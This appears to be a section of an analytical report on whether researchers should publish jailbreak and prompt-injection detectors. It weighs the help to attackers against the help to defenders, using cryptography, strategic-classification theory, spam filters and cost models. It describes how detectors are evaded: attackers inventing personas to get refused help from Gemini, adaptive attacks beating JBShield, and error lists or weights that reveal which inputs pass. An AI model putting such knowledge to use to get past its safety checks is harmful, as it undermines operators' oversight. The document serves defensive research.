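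Shannon's theory also treats a hidden design as part of the key, as when a codebreaker doesn't know which of three types of cipher the sender used. By the same reasoning, if a company doesn't say which of eight well-known public detectors it runs, the secret is worth at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. That gives some protection, but one leaked contract or careless remark could reveal the choice, and the company would then have to install a different detector to have a secret again.

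### Retraining as an expensive change of key

Kerckhoffs considered it essential that users could change the key, but he called this a deceptive advantage. He doubted that an army would manage it during a long campaign. He also pointed out that once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. Similarly, attackers who know a detector's weakness can keep exploiting it until the operator next retrains the detector.

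How often an operator should retrain depends on the cost. Let C be the cost of each retraining, T the number of days between retrainings, λ the chance per day that attackers learn of a serious weakness, and h the harm per day while it stays open. If each retraining closes the weakness, a leak does harm for T/2 days on average, so the daily cost is about

C/T + λ × h × T/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

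T = √(2C / (λh))

A leak matters less when the secret is cheaper to change, because it can be changed more often. Suppose retraining the detector costs $5,000, attackers learn of a weakness once every 50 days on average, and each day of exposure does $1,000 of harm. The best interval between retrainings is then about 22 days. If changing the key cost only $5, as it might for a password, the best interval would be about 17 hours.

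Even weekly retraining doesn't guarantee that a particular weakness disappears. If each retraining has only a 50% chance of fixing a weakness, it stays exposed for an average of one and a half retraining intervals, rather than the half interval it would if retraining always worked. Retraining can also weaken a detector elsewhere, as Tehabsim and colleagues' repair did, whereas changing a cipher key has no such side effect.

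When a small company runs an open guard model unchanged, attackers can get the same weights, and the company may not be able to change them.

### Two checks and a coin

A defender might have two checks but can run only one on each input. Attackers can build an attempt that passes either check, but the other one will catch it.

The defender could choose one check, use it for every input and keep the choice secret. Attackers who don't know the choice have to guess, so the defender catches 50% of their attempts. Attackers who learn the secret always pass. If a share k of attackers know it, and all attackers make equally many attempts, the share of attempts the defender catches is

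(1 − k) × 0.5

If 40% of attackers are informed, the defender catches 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of attempts. The defender could instead announce that a fair coin decides which check each input gets. Knowing this doesn't help anyone predict the next toss, so the defender catches half of the attempts however much attackers know about the policy.

| Share of attackers who know the policy | Caught with a fixed secret choice | Caught with an announced random choice |
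|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

The random policy is never worse in this example, and it is better once anyone learns the secret. It also works better against repeated attempts. Under the fixed policy, an attacker who fails once knows which check is in use and passes on the second try, whereas 25% of attackers fail both tries under the random policy.

Choosing between A and B with a fair coin isn't always best. Suppose A catches 80% of attempts built to pass B, but B catches only 40% of those built to pass A. With a fair coin, attackers will build their attempts to pass A, and the defender will catch only 20% of them. If the defender uses A one third of the time and B two thirds, the catch rate is about 27% for either kind of attempt. The defender should therefore use B more often, even though A seems to be the better check.

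Some attempts may pass both checks, and neither policy stops those. If 20% of attempts do, the random policy catches 40% of the total. Applying both checks to every input catches 80%, but it takes more computing and can raise the false alarm rate. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, both together may flag up to 2%, while a random choice between them still flags 1%.

The example is a small security game, a type of model in which a defender with limited resources commits to a plan and an attacker observes the plan before choosing where to strike. An airport with too few guards might publish the probability of a patrol at each terminal but not the day's schedule. The airport knows how many terminals it has and roughly how much harm an attack on each would do, but an operator of a chat model has no complete list of ways to word a jailbreak and may not know that its checks share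 a gap. Attackers' aims also vary, from curiosity to fraud. According to *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), a defender who doesn't know what the other side wants can't calculate the best plan even for a single round, and has to learn from repeated contact.

### Classifiers that expect people to adapt

Computer scientists have also studied how people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, such as a rule for granting loans. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between an institution and an applicant. The institution publishes its classifier, and the applicant then decides whether to change any of their features before being judged. The institution tries to judge the applicant correctly by their original features, while the applicant tries to be accepted without too much effort or expense.

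Let x be an applicant's original features and y the features after any changes. The classifier f gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The applicant chooses the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose the school wants families who own more than 50 books, and that families will buy up to 19 more to get in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 50, every family with at least 31 books can reach it. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, only families that started with more than 50 can reach it, so the school makes no mistakes even though its rule is public.

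The higher bar forces families with 51 to 69 books to buy more, even though they already deserved a place. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that raising the bar benefits the institution but harms the people it judges. A jailbreak detector with a very strict threshold would similarly burden honest users, such as those who ask harmless questions about computer security.

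Hardt and colleagues can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where an applicant starts and ends, as it does for books. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) takes up this result in a wider setting. Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a robust answer, because a classifier's details can leak and outsiders can often learn them from its decisions. But they accept that in some cases analysis may show that a good classifier needs secrecy.

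Their model fits jailbreaks in one important respect. Rewording a harmful request doesn't make it harmless, just as buying books doesn't make a child a better student. Other assumptions fit less well:

- **Changes have a known cost.** An attacker can often reword a request for almost nothing, and the operator doesn't know the cost. The cost isn't always zero, though, since the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested tended to make a model's answers worse.
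- **Each applicant is judged once.** An attacker can keep trying until the operator suspends the account, and can then open another.
- **Everyone adapts.** The school can set its cutoff at 70 because qualified families will buy the extra books. Most honest users of a chatbot don't know that a detector exists and won't reword a request to suit it.

The most important factor is how hard it is for attackers to change the features a detector uses. If they could change every feature with no effort or drawback, raising the cutoff would no longer separate them from honest users. A published detector is safer when it relies on features attackers can't change without spoiling the request.

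### The price of opacity

Secrecy can make a classifier worse even when no one cheats. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine an institution that designs a classifier for people who know the rule and then keeps the rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from the results of other people, such as friends who applied for loans, and adapt to their guess. The price of opacity is the difference in error rates:

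price of opacity = errors when people guess the rule − errors when they know it

A positive price means that the institution would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

In the school example, suppose the cutoff is still 70 but families wrongly believe it is 69. Families with 51 to 68 books buy just enough to own 69, and those with 69 see no need to buy any. The school rejects all of them, although they all deserve a place. A mistake of one book changes the result for the entire group because people who adapt do only what they think they have to, so they all end up just short of the real cutoff.

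Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the public classifier's error rate. Suppose the public classifier is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the result for 12%. At most 5% can change from wrong to right, so at least 7% must change from right to wrong, and the error rate rises by at least two percentage points.

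They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where individuals lend to one another. They simulated how borrowers would change features such as their use of bank cards. When each borrower had seen only a few other results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. The loss was still about four points when each had seen 4,096 results. Borrowers with few contacts on the site had less to learn from and were more likely to be refused a loan they deserved.

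In Ghalme and colleagues' model, keeping a jailbreak detector secret either helps the defender or makes no difference, provided only attackers adapt to it. The losses in the loan experiment come from deserving borrowers who try to meet the standard and miss, so they don't show that publishing a jailbreak detector would make it more accurate. When only attackers adapt, anyone who misses the standard is an attacker the detector stops. An attacker who knows the exact rule can never do worse than one who guesses, so the price of opacity is zero or negative. This follows from the model's definitions, and Ghalme and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the price is negative.

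Some honest users do adapt, however. A security researcher whose question the detector blocks may reword it several times without knowing what triggered the block. Secrecy does such users the kind of harm Ghalme and colleagues describe, and an operator who knows only the number of blocked requests may mistake that harm for success. Their model also keeps the classifier the same whether or not it is public, so it leaves out any improvements that outside reviewers would suggest.

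Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that companies and governments exaggerate the danger that people will exploit a published rule. They ask how closely the features a rule measures match what it is meant to judge, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. People applying for credit can rarely alter their financial records directly, so they have to change their behaviour. Paying bills on time to improve a credit score may even make someone a better borrower.

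The answers to all three questions make Cofone and Strandburg's general case for disclosure weaker for jailbreak detectors than for credit or school admissions. A detector judges wording or activations, which are only loosely connected to harm. Attackers write the whole input themselves, and if they succeed, the detector's decision is wrong. But Cofone and Strandburg also point out that an institution can disclose some parts of a rule without the rest.

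### What spam filters show about local secrets

Spammers have adapted to email filters for decades, and some of those filters are open source. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), spam filtering motivated one of the earliest models in which a designer commits to a classifier and an opponent then responds to it.

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, publishes its code and standard rules. Each rule raises or lowers a message's score, and the filter marks messages whose score reaches a threshold. Anyone who installs it can change the threshold, add private rules and train its statistical classifier on local mail. Spammers can read the code and test messages on their own copy, but that copy lacks the word statistics that a university or company has built from its own mail. SpamAssassin's users can also update the public rules and consult shared lists of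 servers known to send spam.

This arrangement resembles a published cipher with a local key, although the filter's equivalent of a key is less secret and takes longer to replace. It suggests that publishing a filter's code doesn't necessarily make the filter useless. But it doesn't show how well the same filters would have worked with secret code, so we can't tell how much publication weakened them.

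Reddit, the discussion website, kept a larger part of its defence secret. Its code was open source except for a part that protected its voting system from spambots, according to a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues that Cofone and Strandburg quote. Reddit wanted to be open but judged that publishing this part would let automated accounts make its ratings and comments useless.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam, using reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that spammers lose revenue when they change certain features. For example, a spammer who removes a link to malware makes the message harder to detect but defeats its purpose. Their classifier took these losses into account and outperformed a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed losses were partly wrong. The result came from simulated changes to real data,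 not from spammers who had read the classifier's description.

Jailbreak detectors stand to gain less from local secrets than spam filters do. A spammer usually has to reach thousands of people behind many different filters, so a message that gets past one of them may earn little. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one good answer from one product. A large chatbot may also use the same detector for all its users, so a weakness found through one account would work on every account. The many small companies that run the same open guard model are more like the operators of spam filters. If each company trained the model further on its own traffic, an attacker's copy of the public version would predict that company's verdicts less accurately.

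### Secrecy as one layer

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge that not everyone accepted open design. People used to military security commonly held that a system shouldn't depend on a secret design, but that its owner should keep the design secret anyway, because secrecy may make breaking in harder and especially raise the risk of getting caught. This is the best argument for hiding parts of a jailbreak detector. Attackers who don't know its weaknesses have to make more failed attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice them.

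The benefit depends on how many attackers remain ignorant. Suppose attackers who know a detector's weaknesses succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 10% of the time. If a share k of attackers know them, the overall success rate is

0.1 + 0.5k

When 20% of attackers know the secret detector's weaknesses (k = 0.2), the average attacker's success rate is 20%. Suppose the operator could instead use a better detector with a public design, which holds every attacker to a 25% success rate. The secret detector is the better choice only while fewer than 30% of attackers know its weaknesses. But the operator can't count the people who have learned them and may not hear about a leak until it has done damage.

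False confidence is therefore a more serious danger than the leak itself. If the operator tests the secret detector only with people who know nothing about it, one in ten attacks will succeed. The operator may then remove other safeguards or release a more capable model, expecting that rate to hold. Once the secret leaks, six in ten will succeed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on twelve published defences show how badly a reassuring test can mislead, even when outsiders can check the defence, which they can't do with a secret detector.

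Police surveillance is an example of how heavily an organisation can rely on secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg quote an affidavit in which the head of the FBI's tracking technology unit defended secrecy about devices that locate mobile phones. He said that disclosure could lead to countermeasures and "completely disarm" this kind of surveillance. If he was right, the method had no protection other than secrecy.

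Keeping a detector secret can also reduce the operator's incentive to improve it. Cofone and Strandburg observe that an institution worried about people exploiting its rule can either hide the rule or invest in one that is harder to exploit, and that its private interests may not match the public's. Hiding a weak detector is usually cheaper than building a strong one, and the operator may not bear the consequences if a harmful answer hurts someone other than its customers.

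An operator can avoid some of this false confidence by privately giving testers full details of the detector and judging it by how often they get past it. In the example, they succeed 60% of the time. Secrecy may keep the rate lower in practice, but that benefit might disappear suddenly. Private testing also has limits, since the operator chooses the testers and can withhold the results. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted many reviewers, including sceptical users, and a small hired team can't fully replace them.

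## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

A detector can have the many reviewers that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted only if its developers publish it, which also lets attackers read it. Testing premise 3, that research without harmful text or attack instructions adds negligibly to misuse, requires estimating how much a paper helps attackers. The case for publishing also depends on how much the paper helps defenders.

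Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that determine how much publishing research helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They wrote almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and about AI research in general. But one of their examples is that people can sometimes use the design of a detection system to get better at avoiding detection. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so they don't treat its result as settling whether to publish.

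### What attackers would have learned anyway

A paper gives attackers little help if they would have had the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They might discover it themselves or hear it from other attackers. The invented probe works on a chat model with public weights, so a skilled attacker could train a similar probe on public jailbreaks and see which ones it misses. If that attacker posts the results on a forum, hundreds of others can use them without the same skill. But results from a copy are only a rough guide to the published probe's errors, especially if the published probe's training data was private.

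Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a finding should ignore the possibility that another group will publish it too. Researchers sometimes argue that this possibility makes their own paper harmless. Suppose ten groups have each built a similar detector, and attackers would gain 100 successes a year from reading any one of their papers. Each group can truthfully say that its own paper adds nothing, because nine others are coming. If all ten then publish, attackers still gain the 100 successes.

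Shevlane and Dafoe want each group to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The answer can differ from that of an uplift calculation, which assumes the other nine papers will be published anyway. But if the other nine groups do publish, a group that holds back by following this rule protects nobody, and defenders lose whatever was better about its detector.

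### Which attackers could use the paper

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers will read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and how easily they could turn defensive knowledge into an attack.

They conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Someone who copies jailbreaks from a forum won't read a paper about the invented probe, and an intelligence agency with its own machine-learning researchers could build the probe without the paper. People in the zone can run and adapt someone else's code but couldn't have designed the experiment.

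Each part of a release helps different people. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, since experts could write it from the paper's description. Trained weights mainly help people who can't afford the training. A linear probe is so cheap to train that releasing its weights saves hardly any money, but it does give attackers an exact copy of the probe.

### What defenders could do with it

The same two questions apply to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the defenders are large technology companies, they may be the most likely to make the discovery themselves. That seems true of probes, which both Google and Anthropic have developed. Companies that only buy access to a model over the internet can't run a probe at all. The probe's paper therefore probably most helps companies that host the open chat model themselves and have an engineer but no research team.

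Defenders need more than knowledge, so the framework includes three further factors:

- **People.** Publication does more good if it leads additional researchers to work on the problem. A paper on the invented probe could attract many, since anyone with the open chat model can repeat the test.
- **A working fix.** Some weaknesses need only a small change, but others are part of the basic design. If the probe misses a type of jailbreak because its training data lacked examples, new data may help. If those jailbreaks produce the same activations as harmless requests at that layer, no amount of retraining will separate them.
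- **Getting the fix to everyone.** The operator of one large chatbot can replace its probe for all users at once. If 500 companies have downloaded the probe, each has to install the new version, and some never will.

The more damage an attack could do, the greater the net benefit or harm of publication. Publishing a weakness in a leading chatbot's detector therefore matters more than publishing the same weakness in the detector on a shop's help page, but the possible damage doesn't determine whether publication is good or bad.

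### Why software disclosure is a poor guide

People who find a flaw in a computer program usually warn its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers borrowed arguments from this practice in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 text generators for fear of fake news. A University of Washington team that released Grover, a fake news generator, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students rebuilt a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while software researchers often wait only about a month.

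These arguments often work for software because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in lock systems where one master key opens every door in a building, and wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Landlords and burglars both learned of the weakness, but burglars could act on it much more easily.

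Jailbreak detectors fall between these cases. A large operator can replace a detector as easily as a website can fix its code. But the replacement seldom removes a weakness completely, and it can create new ones, as Tehabsim and colleagues' repair did.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing risky AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion may not hold for jailbreak detectors. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and these habits can't be updated like software. Detectors are software, so this reason hardly applies to them.

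One of Shevlane and Dafoe's reasons for not making a detection system freely available does apply to jailbreak detection. Grover's developers also used it to detect fake articles, and found that articles that passed a first screening were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them.

### The reply that attackers could find it themselves

The usual defence of publishing a weakness is that attackers already know about it or soon will. Biswas (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *Confidently Wrong*. He tested three released detectors of prompt injection, setting each one's threshold to give about 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts. With the thresholds fixed, the miss rate varied from 1% to 97% as he changed the type of attack. The attacks that got through received very low scores, so a company reading those scores would have thought the inputs were safe.

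The paper also includes a working attack, which he describes as deliberately weak, and all the code is public. He argues that a motivated attacker "could rediscover" the technique "with modest effort", whereas defenders had no standard way to measure how low the missed attacks scored. He therefore judges that publication protects more than it harms. He doesn't measure the effort an attacker would need, so this part of the argument rests on his judgement.

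How good the reply is depends on timing. A weakness does harm from the day attackers learn of it until the day defenders close it. In this invented comparison, day 0 is the day the paper would appear:

| Situation | Attackers know from | Defenders close it on | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paper, attackers find it later | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 |
| Paper, fast repair | Day 2 | Day 32 | 30 |
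| Paper, slow repair | Day 2 | Day 110 | 108 |
| No paper, attackers already know | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 |

If attackers already know about a weakness, any paper that speeds up the repair does good. If they would have found it a month later, the paper does good only if it brings the repair forward by more than it brings the attacks forward. Saying that attackers could soon rediscover a weakness is therefore a much weaker defence of publishing than saying they already know about it, although authors tend to use both claims for the same purpose.

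Biswas gives a reason to expect slow repairs. On the type of attack the detectors handled worst, at least 68% of attacks went undetected even with a new threshold chosen specifically for the new inputs. He thinks the detectors need a different kind of training, which their makers can't provide in a week. The makers also had no head start, because he treated publication as the warning and didn't notify them privately. Companies could still respond sooner by no longer treating a low score as proof of safety.

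If attackers need only "modest" effort to find a weakness, so do defenders, and the paper then tells defenders less. Biswas answers that defenders hadn't been looking at the right number. This is convincing for a small company that installs a free detector, but less so for a laboratory with its own testers.

Evidence on how long rediscovery takes is mixed. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that half of secretly known software flaws survive for about five years before anyone else finds and discloses them. Detectors seem easier to study than software, since Tehabsim and colleagues exposed many blind spots by trying jailbreaks that were already public. Biswas's reply is most believable for weaknesses that can be found this way, and least believable for one that took a research team months to find.

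### What real attackers use

Google has published several accounts of how criminals and state-backed groups misuse Gemini. In January 2025, it described a "handful" of cases in which attackers made low-effort attempts to use publicly known jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly. One state-backed group copied public prompts straight into Gemini. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that Google identified misuse by groups from more than 20 countries, but attackers failed to find new techniques or weaknesses.

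Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who did better later that year by lying to Gemini about who they were and why they were asking, which got them help it would otherwise have refused. One group with links to China changed its story after a refusal and kept using the new story once it worked. The group learned this from Gemini's answers, without needing a paper. Google shut down the group's accounts and other assets, and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

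The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls one such invented persona "a simple form of prompt injection". It also describes services that register new accounts automatically so that attackers can get around usage limits. Attackers who can easily replace their accounts have less reason to avoid failed attempts, so an error table is less valuable to them.

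Other attackers avoid the detector. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German article on a later Google report, describes a group linked to China that broke into North American research institutions and set up open-weight models in their cloud accounts. This let the group get around the blocks on commercial AI services. A paper on those services' detectors would not have helped the group do this.

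None of these cases involves a detection paper. They suggest that many attackers rely on old jailbreaks, simple lies and other people's accounts, which supports premise 3 for attackers of ordinary ability. They provide little evidence about the most skilled attackers. Google can see what people type into Gemini but not what they have read, and a jailbreak it doesn't detect may never be reported. The cases also come only from Google, and its competitors may attract different attackers.

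Google (2026) wrote in February that it hadn't seen state-backed groups attack leading AI models directly, but had stopped frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models. So some people outside the laboratories can study an AI system closely, though the ones Google noticed wanted the technology rather than forbidden answers.

Skilled attackers may also be saving their best jailbreaks. In the model in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, after which there is a 50% chance that it no longer works. Its value if it still works grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which happens every τ months. An attacker who waits Δ months can expect a value of

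2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

which is highest at

Δ = h / ln 2 − τ

or at zero, if that number is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then worth keeping for about 13 months, while one with a half-life under about three months is best used at once.

Nobody has checked this model against real attackers, and it rests on the assumption that they plan carefully. If it is roughly right, the attacks in Google's reports understate what some people could do. The model also implies a benefit of publication that would not appear in any record of past attacks. A detection paper that leads operators to close a weakness shortens h and can make a saved jailbreak useless before anyone uses it.

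### AI systems that can study a published defence

The Goldilocks zone depends on how hard a paper is to use, and AI systems may be making papers easier to use. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes AI agents that compare a program before and after a security update. They can work out which flaw the update repaired, then build and test an attack on it, which puts anyone who has not yet installed the update at risk. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

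Attackers have also used AI with older security research. The May edition describes a state-backed group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published software flaws. Others experimented with an add-on that gives a model lessons from more than 85,000 flaws. People had reported those flaws to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016 so that companies could repair them.

All of this evidence concerns software. It shows that attackers use AI to get more out of published security knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much effort AI saves someone studying a jailbreak detector. The saving could be large. In the 2018 analysis that Carlini and colleagues mention, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. If an AI system cut the rebuilding time by 80%, the whole job would take a third as long. Honest reviewers would save the same time, so making detectors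 easier to study isn't bad in itself.

AI systems can also help attackers find weaknesses without any paper. Help with reading and coding lets less skilled people use a paper, which brings them into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. Help with discovery takes more skilled people out of the zone, because they no longer need the paper. The number of people in the zone could rise or fall. It probably rises when a paper comes with code, since adapting a working program is easier than repeating the research behind it.

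### What defenders gain, and the case of JBShield

Defenders gain most directly by adopting a detector they couldn't have built, but publication also lets them compare detectors. Biswas could do this because two companies had released their detectors and other researchers had released test data. He found, for example, that one version of Prompt Guard 2 had an error of only 0.06, where 0 is perfect, on a common measure of how well a detector's scores match reality. That test mixed attacks with many harmless texts, which hid an error of 0.91 on the attacks alone.

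He also reports his own failed attempts. A detector he trained flagged nearly every unfamiliar document, whether or not it contained an attack, so he dropped it from that part of the study. His description could help a company that trains its own detector avoid the same mistake.

Publication can also reveal that a detector is much weaker than its developers believed. JBShield, a detector for text models, flags an input if the model's activations show signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its developers had reported that one class of attack never succeeded against it in some settings, even when they modified the attack to evade it.

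Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test with better-adapted attacks on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Five versions of their method succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and the best reached 53.4%. JBShield also has a component meant to make the model refuse, but up to 30.7% of attacks still succeeded when it was active. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't remove the weakness, which they take as evidence that the detector's design is at fault.

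Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement for JBShield that takes measurements from several layers and several positions in the text, and flags any input whose overall pattern is unusual. It caught every attack that had beaten JBShield. When they designed new attacks with full knowledge of the replacement, at most 7% succeeded, and these took about 13 times as much computation.

The replacement's developers tested it on only one model, and it caught just 58% of the jailbreaks from one existing family whose prompts read like ordinary writing. They also designed the attacks it resisted, as JBShield's developers had done, so an outside team may well find a weakness they missed.

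The case supports publication because outsiders corrected a figure that could have misled any company considering JBShield, and their paper also offered an alternative that seems better. But the case also counts against premise 3. Derya and Sunar could adapt their attacks so well because they knew how JBShield worked, and an attacker with the same skills could have learned it from the same publication. Their paper explains the successful attacks, so anyone already using JBShield in a product now has reason to replace it quickly.

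### Ten thousand attempts

An invented example shows how the gains and losses combine. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year to get past the detectors on various products. Existing detectors catch 60%, so 4,000 succeed. An attempt counts as a success if it gets past the detector, whether or not the model then gives a useful answer.

Researchers publish a better detector, and products that receive 30% of the attempts adopt it. It catches 90% of attempts by most attackers. But 5% of attackers are able to use the paper, and the detector catches only 40% of theirs. If everyone makes equally many attempts and nobody changes targets, the results are:

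| Who attacks which products | Attempts | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers, upgraded products | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Other attackers, upgraded products | 2,850 | 1,140 | 285 |
| All attackers, other products | 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,175 |

Publication prevents 855 successes by ordinary attackers and adds 30 by capable ones, a net reduction of 825, or about a fifth of the original number. If a capable attacker's success does w times as much harm as an ordinary attacker's, publication does net harm when w is more than 28.5 (855 divided by 30).

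Whether w could be that high depends on what the attackers want. If the capable attackers are curious students, w is probably close to 1. If they are organised criminals and most other attackers want to make the model swear, w could be far above 28.5.

The 30% adoption share doesn't affect the figure of 28.5, because wider adoption increases the good and the harm in the same proportion. The share of capable attackers, c, matters a great deal. With the same catch rates, the point at which good and harm balance is

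w = (1 − c) × 0.3 / (c × 0.2)

The upgrade lowers an ordinary attacker's chance of success by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, and raises a capable attacker's by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. If 1% of attackers are capable, publication does net harm only if w exceeds 148.5. If AI tools raise that share to 20%, the threshold falls to 6. At 60% the threshold is 1, so with any larger share, publication would increase even the unweighted number of successes.

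The assumption that attackers stay where they are also favors publication. If every attacker could choose the easiest product instead, capable attackers would all move to the upgraded products, where 300 of their 500 attempts would succeed. Everyone else would move to the products with the old detector, where 3,800 of 9,500 attempts would succeed. The total would be 4,100 successes, slightly more than before publication. Attackers who need a particular model can't move so freely, so the real total would probably be between 4,100 and the total if no one moved.

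### When the detector is already in use

The calculation changes if a company already runs the better detector secretly on all its traffic. Suppose it catches 90% of everyone's attempts, so that 1,000 of 10,000 succeed. If the company discloses the details and capable attackers use them, 300 of their 500 attempts succeed instead of 50. The other attackers still succeed 950 times. The total rises by a quarter to 1,250, even though the disclosure contains no attack instructions, so Premise 3 is false for this detector.

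This result leaves out any improvement to the detector from outside scrutiny and any adoption by other companies. Scrutiny could offset the loss if it lowered the miss rate for ordinary attackers from 10% to about 7.4%. Adoption could also offset it if the other companies face the same mix of attackers and are replacing a detector that catches 60% of attempts. If every success is equally harmful, those companies would together need to face about 910 attempts a year. If a capable attacker's success is ten times as harmful as an ordinary attacker's, they would need to face about 13,500, which is more than the first company faces. If it is more than 28.5 times as harmful, adoption increases the total harm.

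The two examples use the same catch rates for the new detector but differ in what it replaces. In the first, most attackers go from facing a weak detector to a strong one. In the second, they already face the strong one, and the only immediate change is that some of them learn how it works. The first example usually fits a university group with an unused detector, and the second is closer to the case of a laboratory describing the detector on its main product.

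### Numbers that nobody has

Authors can estimate some of these inputs. An adaptive test roughly estimates how often people who have read the paper will get past the detector, though JBShield shows how far off the developers' own test can be. A company can measure how much better the new detector does on its own traffic. Downloads give some indication of adoption, but many people download a detector without ever using it to protect a product.

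The share of attackers who could use a paper is much harder to estimate. Operators count only the attempts they flag, and the attackers most likely to benefit from a paper are the most likely to go unnoticed. If 1% of flagged attempts look skilled, an operator can't infer that 1% of all attempts are skilled.

The harm from each success is no easier to estimate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that harms from AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Without better data, nobody can say whether a typical capable attacker does two times or two hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one.

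Two researchers could therefore accept every catch rate in the first example and still disagree about publishing. Both might think that capable attackers' successes are 20 times as harmful. If one thinks that 1% of attackers are capable, that figure is far below the balance point of 148.5. If the other thinks that 20% are capable, it is more than three times the balance point of 6.

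## What can be withheld, and what a risk statement should say

Authors can hold back one artefact and publish the rest, so researchers who disagree about how many attackers could use a paper may still agree on which parts of it to release.

### Six choices instead of one

| Withheld item | Cost to people who check or use the work | Protection it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Code | They must write it again, and a different result may come from their own version | Delays attackers who can adapt a program but couldn't write it |
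| Training data | They can't look for duplicates or for shortcuts like those Fomin found | Hides what the detector has never seen, unless the data is already public |
| Weights | They can't run the same detector or try to defeat it | Denies attackers a private copy, unless they can train a close one |
| Threshold | They can't reproduce the exact error rates | Little, because it matters only for attempts that score near it |
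| Error examples | They learn how often the detector fails but not on what | Keeps back a list of inputs known to pass |
| Query access | They can't test the detector at all if the weights are also secret | Denies attackers verdicts, except those that a product reveals |

Error examples can be the most sensitive item on the list. Suppose the invented probe is tested on 1,000 jailbreaks from a public collection and misses 50. Someone who picks a jailbreak from the collection at random has a 5% chance of getting past the probe. With a list of the 50, that chance rises to 100% until someone changes the probe. Researchers could instead publish the miss rate for each type of jailbreak and print examples only of false alarms, which defenders also need and attackers have little use for.

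Withholding an item protects nothing if readers can work it out from what is released. Anyone with the weights and the public test set can run the probe to produce the list of 50, and anyone with the code and public training data can produce something close to the weights. A hosted service that allows 500 queries a day would let one user reconstruct the list in two days. Authors need to decide what they want to keep from attackers, then check whether anything they release would reveal it.

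Fomin withholds his trained probes and the activations he extracted, but this may protect little. Readers could probably rebuild the probes, and they can reproduce the activations, about 430 million numbers for one layer of his main chat model, by running every prompt through the model. Fomin claims only that the release offers attackers "limited additional uplift" beyond what they can already get.

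### What DoubtProbe redacts

Yin and colleagues release more than Fomin does. Their detector, DoubtProbe, consists of general-purpose language models with written instructions, so there are no specially trained weights to withhold. They publish the code, test inputs and results, and print the detector's instructions in an appendix. Anyone with access to a similar language model can run the detector, so fully describing this design is almost the same as releasing it.

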